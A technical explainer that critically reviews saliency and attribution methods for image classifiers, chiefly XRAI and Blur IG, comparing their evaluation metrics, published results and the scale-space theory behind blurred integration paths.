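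XRAI's lead over IG is much larger. On ResNet50, adding a white baseline to the black one raised IG's SIC by 0.060, and grouping the resulting attributions into regions added another 0.174. On Inception, the gains were 0.071 and 0.119. Most of the improvement therefore came from the regions. The table doesn't show how much of the gain from regions depends on the attributions, because it has no row for XRAI's segments in a random order or ranked by an edge detector. Compact segments might score fairly well under SIC even with a poor ranking.

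In the lower rows, random order scores 0.445 on ResNet50, so black-baseline IG, at 0.515, is only 0.070 above chance. On AIC for the same network, even an edge detector beats both black-baseline IG and the plain gradient. Edges are informative to almost any classifier, so restoring them first raises the score whether or not they explain the prediction.

### Overlap with the object

The 2019 paper also reports localisation scores on ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random object pixel outranks a random background pixel, with ties counting half. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object with the share of the object that the map highlights. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the map and the outline, so lower is better.

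| Method | AUC | F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

XRAI wins clearly here, but a map scores higher for covering the whole object, whether or not the model used all of it. Suppose a network recognises goldfinches only by their heads, and the head is a fifth of the bird. A perfectly accurate map highlights the head and gives every other pixel zero. Every head pixel outranks every background pixel, and the rest of the bird ties with the background, so the AUC is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. A map that wrongly highlights the whole bird gets 1.0. XRAI's edge-based segments help it in this test even when the ranking is mediocre.

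Kapishnikov and colleagues noted that the localisation rankings resembled those from their information curves, and suggested that the curves could replace localisation tests where no object outlines exist. The resemblance is loose, since Grad-CAM is level with XRAI on the curves but far behind it on overlap, and IG with four random baselines, the best IG variant on the ResNet50 curves, comes last on the localisation measures AUC and MAE. Even close agreement would be weak support, because both tests give higher scores to compact regions on the main object.

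The gap between overlap and faithfulness is clearer in medical images. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores differed substantially when the researchers hid the highlighted patches and measured the drop in the classifier's confidence. Two methods scored nearly the same on that test but produced noticeably different maps for scans with no lesion.

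Localisation scores also depend on details that papers often omit. In *IDGI*, a paper on removing noise from IG-type maps, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) computed F1 and MAE at the best threshold for each map on each photograph. This makes every method look better than it would in use, because a user without the outline could not find that threshold. In *Strengthening Interpretability*, Singhi and Kumari (2024) tried to reproduce the IDGI results but had to skip the localisation scores, because no one had published the code. They also could not tell which of the three versions of the ImageNet segmentation set to use, since neither Yang's team nor the papers behind XRAI, Blur IG and Guided IG had stated it.

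### What file size measures

File size measures how hard an image is to compress, which is only roughly related to how useful the image is to a classifier. Gravel takes many bytes but may be irrelevant, and the label "goldfinch" may depend on a plain yellow patch that takes few. If a network does rely on the gravel, an accurate map has to include it, even though that increases the file size.

Yang and colleagues objected that the bokeh images are spread unevenly over the information levels. Some groups near the low end contain few images, which makes the curve erratic there. They replaced file size with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), an established measure of how alike two images look. It compares the images' structure at several scales and runs from 0 to 1. In their test, MS-SSIM spread the images more evenly and gave smoother curves.

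Replacing file size with MS-SSIM also changed the comparison between methods. On the InceptionV3 network, the SIC score rose from 0.087 to 0.211 for black-baseline IG and from 0.029 to 0.179 for the plain gradient, so a threefold difference shrank to about 18%. On the same network, Guided IG scores lower than IG with file size but slightly higher with MS-SSIM. Yang and colleagues did not test XRAI, so it is unclear how much of its 2019 lead depends on the use of file size. MS-SSIM is no closer than file size to measuring evidence for a class, because it was built to match human judgements of similarity, and restoring a patch of gravel raises it too.

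Absolute SIC scores from different papers can't be compared, so a score is meaningful only relative to others in the same table. For black-baseline IG on an Inception network, the 2019 paper reports 0.530, Yang and colleagues report 0.087, and Singhi and Kumari report 0.016. The last two used the same blur-and-restore design on the same set of photographs, but with separately written code and pretrained networks from different software libraries.

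Other researchers have kept the curves but changed the axis. *DEX-AR* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, still uses WebP file size but rescales it so that the fully obscured image counts as 0 and the original as 1. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) redefines the information levels for microscope slides of tissue, where each label applies to a whole slide and the test restores informative patches of that slide.

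### Insertion and deletion

SIC is a variant of the insertion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised in 2018 together with its opposite, the deletion test. Let $z_k$ be the blurred photograph with its $k$ top-ranked pixels restored, and $w_k$ the original photograph with its $k$ top-ranked pixels set to zero. With $n$ pixels in all, the scores are

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(z_k), \qquad \text{Deletion} = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(w_k)$$

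A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Both tests count pixels, where SIC counts bytes.

The insertion and deletion tests can disagree because insertion, like SIC, tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction can survive without them. For example, if a classifier can recognise a dog from either eye, restoring one eye is enough to bring the prediction back, so an insertion test hardly distinguishes a map that ranks both eyes first from a map that ranks one eye first and the other last. Deletion does distinguish them, because the score stays high until both eyes are gone. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which methods that did well on one test did poorly on the other.

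Both tests also assume that one ranking can give the best set of pixels at every size. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that this requires the best set of $n$ pixels to be contained in the best set of $n+1$. If it isn't, a ranking with the best possible area under the curve may still pick the wrong pixels at a particular size. XRAI's masks are always nested, since the algorithm never removes a segment.

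A larger problem is the choice of value that replaces a deleted pixel. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that this choice can decide which method scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with weights 1 and 3 and pixel values 6 and 1. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, which is 6 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so the first matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, which is 0.5 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more. Accordingly, Picard and colleagues found that IG is among the optimal methods when the test replaces pixels with zeros, and that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds noise.

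The same algebra applies to SIC if we ignore file size. Let $b_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the blurred copy. Restoring the pixel changes the output of a linear model by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is exactly the attribution IG would give with the blurred copy as its baseline. Black-baseline IG measures attributions relative to a black image instead, and part of its low score may come from that mismatch. The mismatch also affects any comparison with Blur IG, whose path starts from a blurred image.

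### Images unlike the training data

A network that has never seen half-blurred photographs may respond oddly to them, even if the map is accurate. Kapishnikov and colleagues knew of this objection, but chose blur because cutting out regions with a hard border also has side effects, and bokeh images at least resemble real photographs. They also cited the random order's poor scores as evidence that the blurred background was not producing the predictions.

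This reply works better for XRAI than for its rivals, because a sharp dog on a blurred lawn looks like a portrait photograph, while a blurred dog with thousands of sharp specks doesn't look like any photograph. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, deleted, blurred or averaged out randomly chosen pixels, and the classifiers changed their predictions even when most of the content was still visible. In their tests of convolutional networks, all three ways of removing pixels ranked SmoothGrad first, and they suspect that its scattered maps helped it. Scatter helps in such tests because any drop in the score counts as a success. In SIC, scattered specks probably keep the score down, which should count against the map. Some of XRAI's advantage over grainy IG maps could therefore come from this effect, which the 2019 tables don't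 separate out.

Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar such images are by comparing the network's internal response to each altered image with its nearest match in the training data. Deletion rankings of more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 changed with the fill. Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 fills, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Their explanation is that insertion gives the highest scores to maps that bring the image back close to the training data in the fewest steps. They did not test SIC, but SIC starts from a fully blurred image in the same way.

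In the breast MRI tests, Poolpol and colleagues found that a bad fill can erase the differences between methods. When they painted patches with an extreme dark value, every method had a deletion score between 0.346 and 0.358, and random order had 0.355. Their network was a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so they could also remove patches from its computation. Grad-CAM then scored 0.336, against 0.512 for random order. The convolutional networks of 2019 don't allow this because they need a value at every pixel.

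Cohen and colleagues instead had an image generator repaint the highlighted area as the network's second-choice class, and checked whether the prediction switched to that class. On all three convolutional networks, this separated real maps from random ones better than the older fills did. The 22 participants in a study also overwhelmingly preferred the maps that scored better on the new test. Their preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because people would also prefer a map of the tumour to an accurate map of the cross. Picard and colleagues also object to generators that fill a gap to match its surroundings. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, such a generator will replace the snow with more snow. Naming the second-choice class in the request reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out.

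### Retraining, and scores as targets

Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids testing a network on altered images unlike those it was trained on. The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, lost information is a better explanation than the network's unfamiliarity with altered images. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several attribution methods scored close to a random ranking.

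Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the test examines the new network, which may have learned to use features the old one ignored. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map like XRAI's is used to remove a neat bird-shaped region, the new network could learn to recognise the outline of the hole, and the map would score badly because it was precise. ROAD (Remove and Debias), a later test, doesn't retrain the network. It replaces each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its surroundings, and compares the effect of removing the most relevant pixels first with that of removing the least relevant first.

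Domeniconi and colleagues used their pasted shapes to check some of these tests against known answers. ROAD tracked the true quality of the maps better than Average Drop, a widely used test that multiplies the image by the map and records the model's loss of confidence. A map with 0.5 at all but two pixels scored well on Average Drop, presumably because multiplying by it only darkens the picture. They did not check SIC or AIC. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM that beat leading methods on existing metrics, and reports that remove-and-retrain, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently.

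Some researchers now train explanation methods directly on these scores. Møller and colleagues train a network to output maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) optimises for insertion and deletion together. When a method has been trained on a test, a high score on that test is no longer independent evidence that its maps are right. Møller and colleagues therefore report other checks, including weight randomisation.

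## Blur IG (2020), which follows a path of blurred images

Unlike XRAI, which keeps IG's path and refines the resulting attributions, Blur IG changes the path while still giving every pixel its own attribution. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it back to the original, adding up gradients along the way. Xu and colleagues chose this path because of how a photograph changes along the straight line from a noise or black image.

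### Features that were never in the photograph

An attribution method compares the network's output on an image with its output on altered versions of it. If an alteration removes something and the score falls, what it removed probably mattered. Xu and colleagues relate this to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation, in which "A caused B" implies that B would not have happened without A. But an alteration can also add something. The score may then change because the network has detected a new object, and the map will highlight a feature that the photograph doesn't contain.

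IG with a noise baseline runs this risk. Halfway along the straight line, each pixel is the average of its true value and a random one, so the image is full of specks that are not in the photograph. On photographs of a starfish and a fur coat, IG with a random baseline assigned attribution to spots outside the relevant areas. Averaging over several random baselines weakens the spots, but Xu and colleagues considered this a heuristic fix that requires extra computation.

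A black baseline is safer in this respect. Dimming a photograph creates nothing new, because a pixel that is brighter than its neighbours stays brighter until they all reach zero. However, dark pixels get no credit, as in the black beetle example.

Xu and colleagues also argued that single pixels are the wrong thing to change. One pixel in a photograph almost never matters by itself, because the information is in edges and textures. They wanted a path that removes these without adding new ones.

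### The blur path and its integral

Let $z(x,y)$ be the brightness of the photograph at position $(x,y)$. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve:

$$L(x,y,\alpha) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} \frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\, e^{-\frac{m^2+n^2}{\alpha}}\, z(x-m,\,y-n)$$

(The paper has $x^2+y^2$ in the exponent, but it should be $m^2+n^2$, because the weights must depend on the distance to the neighbour.) The number $\alpha$ controls the amount of blur and equals $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the bell curve in pixels. At $\alpha = 0$ the image is the original photograph.

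Blur IG is the path method that follows these images from blurred to sharp:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is the gradient of the class score with respect to one pixel of the blurred image. The second is the rate at which that pixel's brightness changes as the blur changes. A program approximates the integral with $s$ blurred images, at $\alpha_i = i\,\alpha_{\max}/s$:

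$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y) \approx -\frac{\alpha_{\max}}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(x,y,\alpha_i)}\,\frac{\partial L(x,y,\alpha_i)}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

The printed sum lacks the minus sign, which is needed because the integral runs from large $\alpha$ down to zero. Without the sign, evidence for the class would come out as evidence against it. The program computes the second factor by blurring the photograph by two nearly equal amounts and dividing the difference between the two images by the difference between the two amounts.

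IG multiplies the gradient by the fixed distance $(x_i - x'_i)$, but in Blur IG this factor changes along the path. Blurring a photograph of a black beetle on a light background mixes the background into the beetle and brightens its centre. The centre pixel can therefore get credit even though it is black in the photograph.

### Why fine detail disappears first

Blurring follows the same equation as heat spreading through a metal plate. To see this, write $G$ for the bell-curve weights $\frac{1}{\pi\alpha}e^{-r^2/\alpha}$, with $r^2 = x^2 + y^2$, and differentiate them in two ways:

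$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial\alpha} = \left(\frac{r^2}{\alpha^2} - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)G, \qquad \nabla^2 G = \left(\frac{4r^2}{\alpha^2} - \frac{4}{\alpha}\right)G$$

Here $\nabla^2$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along the two axes. The second expression is four times the first. The blurred image is a weighted sum of shifted copies of $G$, so the same relation holds for the image:

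$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha} = \frac14\nabla^2 L$$

This is the diffusion equation. The Laplacian is negative where a pixel is brighter than the average of its immediate surroundings and positive where it is darker, so blurring dims bright spots and brightens dark ones.

Xu and colleagues substitute this into the integral and get a second form of Blur IG:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG} = \frac14\int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L}\cdot\big[(\nabla^2 G) * z\big]\,d\alpha$$

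The star stands for the same sliding weighted sum as in the blur. The filter $\nabla^2 G$, called the Laplacian of Gaussian, is a standard edge detector. At a given blur, it responds to edges of about that size and only weakly to much finer or coarser ones. So at each point on the path, Blur IG multiplies the network's gradient by a map of the photograph's edges at one scale.

The Laplacian makes the maps look clean, but they call for caution because its edge drawing comes from the photograph alone, not the network. Just as IG's factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ adds a faint copy of the photograph to the map, the Laplacian can add a faint edge drawing, even for a network with random weights. The 2020 paper includes no randomisation test to measure how strong this effect is.

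A pattern of stripes shows how the equation sorts detail by size. Take $z = \sin(\omega x)$, whose wavelength is $\lambda = 2\pi/\omega$ pixels. The Laplacian of a sine wave is the same wave multiplied by $-\omega^2$, so the solution of the diffusion equation is

$$L = e^{-\omega^2\alpha/4}\sin(\omega x) = e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}\sin(\omega x)$$

Blurring reduces the stripes' contrast without changing their position or wavelength. The rate of decay is proportional to $\omega^2$, so stripes half as wide decay four times as fast. The table gives the remaining contrast after three amounts of blur.

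| Wavelength | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10 pixels | 82% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 40 pixels | 99% | 89% | 64% |

Any photograph is a sum of such waves, and blurring acts on each separately, so fur vanishes long before the dog's outline does. Contrast also matters. Xu and colleagues note that the fainter of two equally small features disappears at a smaller $\alpha$.

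### The causality axiom

Xu and colleagues used scale-space theory to argue for Gaussian blur over other ways of removing detail. A scale space is a set of increasingly coarse versions of one image. Computer vision researchers developed the theory in the 1980s to handle objects of different sizes. Its basic requirement is that a coarse image should simplify the finer ones without adding anything.

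Jan Koenderink turned this requirement into the causality axiom in 1984. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny (1994), in *Linear scale-space*, explain it with surfaces of equal brightness. Stacking the images in order of increasing blur and joining all the points with the same grey value produces such a surface. It may close as the blur increases, which happens when a spot disappears, but no surface may begin partway up the stack, because a grey value would then appear in a place with nothing below it to come from.

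An equivalent condition is easier to check: a point at a local maximum must not get brighter as the blur increases, and a point at a local minimum must not get darker (Lindeberg, 1994, *Scale-Space for N-Dimensional Discrete Signals*). Gaussian blur satisfies it. At a local maximum of brightness, neither second derivative can be positive, so the Laplacian is at most zero, and by the diffusion equation the point cannot get brighter.

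Xu and colleagues illustrate the axiom with the curve $x^2 + 1$, whose only minimum is 1. Blurring turns the curve into $x^2 + 1 + \sigma^2$, which raises the minimum and creates no others. Dimming towards black multiplies the curve by a number below 1, which lowers the minimum towards 0 and breaks the axiom. Mixing in noise creates new minima.

The axiom is a strong argument against noise baselines but a weak one against a black baseline. Xu and colleagues concede that dimming satisfies a weaker version of causality, since it creates no new extrema. It fails the full version only because a dark spot gets darker with the rest of the image, which few people would call a new feature. A better reason to avoid the black baseline is that black pixels receive no attribution.

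### Why only the Gaussian qualifies

Blur IG's formal justification is a theorem that Gaussian blur is the only way to produce coarser images that meets certain conditions. The coarser images must come from a weighted average that uses the same weights everywhere. The weights must be symmetric, and the image must change continuously with the amount of blur. Blurring by $t_1$ and then $t_2$ must have the same effect as blurring once by $t_1 + t_2$ (the semi-group property). The last condition is causality.

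Lindeberg's proof for images made of pixels shows how these conditions rule out nearly every way of blurring. The semi-group property and continuity imply that each pixel's brightness changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the pixels in the current image, with fixed weights. If a distant pixel had a positive weight, causality would fail in an image with a very faint speck, black neighbours around it, and one bright pixel at that distance. The speck is a local maximum, but the bright pixel would make it brighter. A negative weight fails in the same way with a speck slightly darker than its surroundings. So only a pixel's immediate neighbours can influence how its brightness changes.

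In a flat patch, every pixel is both a maximum and a minimum, so its brightness cannot change and the weights must add up to zero. The neighbours' weights also cannot be negative. These constraints give a rule that moves each pixel towards the values of its neighbours, which is the diffusion equation on a grid. For continuous images, the corresponding argument gives the ordinary diffusion equation, whose solution is Gaussian blur.

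Plain averaging, by contrast, can create structure. Lindeberg's *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* gives the example of a row of pixels with values 0, 2, −3, 2, 0. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours gives −1/3, 1/3, −1/3 for the middle three pixels, so the lowest point in the row becomes a small peak. Weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 give 1/4, −1/2, 1/4 instead, so the middle pixel remains the lowest.

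The 2017 case for IG also rested on axioms, but its symmetry axiom does not depend on where features are in the picture. Xu and colleagues argue that such a condition suits inputs without geometry, and that for photographs it makes more sense to put conditions on the images along the path. They still rely on Friedman's theorem to justify using a path method, a step that later theorists disputed.

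### Two hills and a ridge

The guarantee is weaker for real photographs than the 2020 paper suggests. Lindeberg's 1990 paper, which Xu and colleagues cite for the theorem, shows that on a grid of pixels the same conditions lead to slightly different weights, made from Bessel functions. The Blur IG formula uses a Gaussian sampled at the pixel positions. In one dimension, blurring the sharp original with the sampled weights never adds extrema, but going from one blurred version to another can add some unless the ratio of the two $\alpha$ values is an odd whole number. The two kinds of weights become more alike as the blur grows, so the flaw probably matters only for the finest detail.

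In two dimensions, any blur can create new extrema. Lindeberg repeats an example by Lifshitz and Pizer that treats an image as a landscape with two hills, where height represents brightness. The lower hilltop is not a local maximum at first, because a narrow ridge rises from it to the higher one. Blurring wears away the ridge much faster than the broad hills, so the lower hilltop eventually becomes a new local maximum.

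Lindeberg did not think this was harmful, since the ridge is a fine detail and ought to disappear before the hills do. But Xu and colleagues say that more blur should only remove features, which is too strong a claim for photographs. Gaussian blur guarantees only that existing extrema do not grow stronger.

A larger problem is that Xu and colleagues conclude from a theorem about images that the explanations will be free of artefacts too. A classifier can treat smoothness itself as evidence. When they followed photographs of lemons along the blur path, the most common wrong label just before "lemon" was "ping-pong ball". Blurring had added nothing to the picture, but removing the texture of the peel was enough to make the network favour another class. With softmax scores, a rise for "ping-pong ball" also lowers the score for "lemon". Part of the lemon's attribution may therefore reflect how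 the network distinguishes lemons from smooth balls. This may be useful to know, but the causality axiom doesn't prevent it.

### Attribution by scale

Blur IG can also show at what level of detail the evidence for a class appears. To do this, one adds up only part of the integral. For the stretch of the path from blur $\sigma_a$ to the smaller blur $\sigma_b$, the attributions of all the pixels sum to

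$$F(L_{\sigma_b}) - F(L_{\sigma_a})$$

Completeness also applies to part of a path: the attributions from that part sum to the change in score along it. For example, if "Maltese dog" scores 0.05 at $\sigma = 3$ and 0.95 on the sharp photograph, the attributions from the last stretch sum to 0.90. You can find these totals without gradients by running the network on the blurred images and subtracting the scores. Gradients are needed to locate the evidence within the picture. On a photograph of a jackfruit, the coarse part of the path highlighted the stem and the overall shape, and the fine part highlighted the spiky skin.

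Xu and colleagues found that most of the attribution for "steel arch bridge" built up between $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$, while most of the attribution for "Maltese dog" built up between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$. Their explanation is that the network needs fine detail to distinguish a Maltese from other breeds. The difference is not simply that dogs are smaller, because ImageNet photographs usually frame dogs and bridges at a similar size.

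Stripes of wavelength $\lambda$, like those in the earlier example, lose contrast fastest, per unit of $\sigma$, at $\sigma = \lambda/2\pi$. The range from 6 to 3 therefore corresponds to patterns that repeat every 38 to 19 pixels, and the range from 3 to 0 corresponds to finer patterns.

One should be careful about concluding that the network relies only on coarse features for bridges, because the path always restores coarse detail before fine detail, and this order affects which features get credit. If either the arch of a bridge or its rivets alone would be enough for the prediction, the arch gets all the credit because it reappears first. If the network needs both, the rivets get all the credit because the score doesn't rise until they appear. The scale at which a prediction appears on this path shows how the network responds to blurred photographs, which is only indirect evidence of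 what it uses in a sharp one.

The spacing of the steps matters too. An example in *pytorch attribution*, a version of the method for the PyTorch software framework, uses a maximum blur of $\sigma = 50$ and 100 steps. If these steps were equal in $\alpha$, as in the published sum, each would cover 50 units of $\alpha$, and the least blurred image would already have $\sigma = 5$. The whole range in which the Maltese dog becomes recognisable would fall inside a single step. Equal steps in $\sigma$ avoid this, because each one then covers half a pixel. The integral in terms of $\sigma$ is

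$$\mathrm{BlurIG} = \int_{\infty}^{0}\frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L}\,\sigma\,\nabla^2 L\;d\sigma$$

The completeness check would usually reveal bad spacing, because the attributions would no longer add up to the change in the score. Later methods build paths directly from frequencies and make this kind of choice explicit.

### Is there really no baseline?

Xu and colleagues list not needing a baseline among the main advantages of Blur IG. In the formula, the path begins at infinite blur, so the user doesn't choose a starting image. A program has to use a finite maximum blur, however, and they advise making it large enough that the most blurred image contains no information, which is also the condition for a good baseline. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the most blurred image's score, so the most blurred image is a baseline in the ordinary sense.

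Other researchers have read the method this way. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) describes Blur IG as IG with blurred images in place of black or white ones, and Singhi and Kumari also describe it as following a path from a baseline to the input.

Even infinite blur would require a choice of values for the area beyond the photograph's borders. If the software treats that area as black, infinite blur spreads the photograph's light over an endless dark plane and produces a black image. If the software mirrors the photograph at its borders, the result is a uniform image in the photograph's average colour.

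A linear model shows the effect of this hidden baseline. Let $F = \sum_i w_i z_i$, and let $b$ be the most blurred image. The gradient for pixel $i$ is $w_i$ all along the path, so it comes out of the integral:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = w_i\int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha = w_i\,(z_i - b_i)$$

This is exactly what IG gives with $b$ as its baseline. A pixel whose value is the same in the blurred image therefore gets no attribution. With mirrored borders and strong blur, these are the pixels of the photograph's average colour.

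In a deep network, the choice of path can change the attributions. As the image sharpens, a pixel's brightness can rise and then fall back to its starting value. If the gradient differs between the rise and the fall, Blur IG can give that pixel credit. IG gives no credit to a pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the image, whichever baseline is used, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero.

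Blur IG requires the user to choose a maximum blur instead of a baseline image. This is an improvement because the starting image comes from the photograph itself, and a user can easily test the chosen blur by running the network on the most blurred image and checking that the class score is close to zero. If the score stays near zero over a range of large blurs, the total attribution hardly depends on where in that range the path starts, though its distribution over the pixels still might.

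Google Cloud's *BlurBaselineConfig* makes the blurred baseline optional and uses a black one if the user does not set the amount of blur. The straight line from the blurred baseline to the photograph loses the causality property. Suppose a photograph has a small speck of brightness 0.2 in a hollow of brightness 0.1, surrounded by a wide bright area, so that heavy blur raises the hollow's brightness to 0.8. Along the straight line from the photograph to the blurred image, the speck gets brighter at once, while it is still a local maximum. Gaussian blur would first merge the speck into the hollow and then brighten both.

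### Tests on photographs

The 2020 paper compares maps from Blur IG, Grad-CAM and random-baseline IG for an Inception-ResNet-v2 classifier trained on ImageNet. In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a container as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the label on the packaging, while Grad-CAM and IG highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour without such a label as "water jug", which suggests that the label mattered. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, but they compared different photographs instead of editing the label out of one, so something else could have differed.

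To test whether the blur path passes through more natural images than IG's path, Xu and colleagues took 100 classes and 50 correctly classified photographs from each. For every photograph, they recorded the last wrong label on the path before the network's prediction settled on the right one. They reasoned that if the images are natural, this label should be plausible to a person. They measured plausibility with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, with "Maltese" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The distance between two labels is the total number of steps from both labels up to their nearest shared ancestor.

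The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. A statistical test for a true difference greater than 0.25 only just reached significance, with $t = 1.674$ against a threshold of 1.660. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so a test for any difference would have given a $t$ of about 2.9. The blur path therefore probably does better on this measure, but not by much. With average distances of eight or nine steps, the last wrong label on either path was usually only distantly related to the right one.

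Xu and colleagues say they also ran the comparison for black-baseline IG, but they don't report the average. That figure would have been more informative, since the black baseline is the usual choice and creates no new extrema. WordNet distance is also a rough measure of what looks natural. For lemons, the most common last wrong label was "jackfruit" on IG's path and "ping-pong ball" on the blur path. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in WordNet because both are fruits, but a ping-pong ball looks more like a lemon. For the junco, a small bird, IG's most common last wrong label was "stingray", which is a poor match in both category and appearance.

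The localisation scores come from 9,684 ImageNet photographs and use the same three measures as the XRAI paper. Blur IG had an AUC of 0.738, an F1 of 0.693 and a mean absolute error of 0.209. It beat every version of IG on all three, but its AUC was only 0.009 above that of IG with black and white baselines. Its AUC was also just below Grad-CAM's 0.742 and far below XRAI's 0.836. Xu and colleagues attribute XRAI's lead to its segments, which make maps of natural photographs more coherent but less faithful to the model.

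### Retinal images

Xu and colleagues expected Blur IG to do better where small details matter, as in photographs of the retina. They used an Inception-V4 network that predicts diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) and compared the maps with outlines of the damaged areas on 141 images.

| Method | AUC | F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.831 | 0.293 | 0.061 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.828 | 0.307 | 0.062 |
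| IG, four random baselines | 0.827 | 0.344 | 0.060 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.818 | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.817 | 0.249 | 0.058 |
| XRAI | 0.805 | 0.285 | 0.068 |

The paper states that Blur IG does better than XRAI and Grad-CAM on this task. This is true of AUC and F1, but Grad-CAM has the lowest error. Blur IG is not clearly better or worse than plain IG. Its AUC is 0.003 higher than that of IG with a black baseline, but its F1 is 0.014 lower. IG with four random baselines, which Xu and colleagues criticise for spurious spots, beats Blur IG on both F1 and error. With 141 images and no error bars, the small gaps are weak evidence that any method is better than another.

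All the F1 scores are low, probably because the lesions are small. If lesions cover 1% of the retina, a map that highlights all of them and 10% of the healthy area marks about ten times as much healthy tissue as diseased. AUC is less sensitive to this because it depends only on the ranking.

Two individual cases support Blur IG more strongly than the averages do. The first retina had fatty deposits, small haemorrhages and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Random-baseline IG highlighted some of the deposits but also a bright camera artefact on the optic disc. Blur IG highlighted the lesions but not the artefact. The second retina had abnormal new blood vessels on the optic disc, a sign of advanced disease. Grad-CAM gave this area only negative attribution. Both IG and Blur IG highlighted it, but IG also highlighted many spots with no apparent clinical meaning.

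A doctor would prefer Blur IG's map in both cases, but it is less certain that this map describes the network more accurately. If the camera artefact raised the network's score, IG correctly highlighted it, and an engineer would want to know. Covering the bright spot and running the network again would have shown whether the artefact raised the score, but the paper doesn't report this test.

### Shape and colour

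Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Blur IG is biased towards shape, while IG is biased towards colour. In their example, a photograph of a baboon, IG highlighted the animal's pink face and bottom when the baseline was a greyscale copy of the photograph, and the light parts when the baseline was black. Blur IG highlighted the outline, especially the head and limbs.

These results follow from the formulas. With a greyscale baseline, only colour changes along IG's path, so IG can attribute the score only to colour. Blurring instead removes edges but keeps broad areas of colour until the blur is strong. If a network can recognise a lemon partly from a yellow blur, that part of the score may already be present in the most blurred image, and Blur IG does not attribute it to any pixel. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on colour would learn more from IG with a greyscale baseline.

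### The violin and the word "music"

The last application was to an audio network, a modified ResNet-50 that labels short clips with several of 635 classes. Its input is a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other, so Blur IG works on it as it does on a photograph.

Xu and colleagues first followed the predictions for violin recordings as the blur increased. The top label changed from "violin" to "synthesizer" or "singing bowl", then to "sine wave", and finally to "silence". They took this as a sign that the path is natural, because synthesizers and singing bowls sound smoother than violins. These label changes are another case in which removing detail creates evidence for a different class.

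The network labelled the same clip both "violin" and "music", but the explanations for the two labels differed. They might be expected to match if the network recognised music by recognising a violin. For "violin", total attribution was positive in the upper half of the pitch range and negative in the lower half, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "music", the signs were reversed. Seven violin recordings showed much the same split.

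The printed ratio for "music" is −33 to 1. If the order is the same as for "violin", the total is negative, and by completeness the "music" score must have been higher on the most blurred spectrogram than on the original. That would be strange for a path that ends in silence, so the two numbers may be printed in the wrong order.

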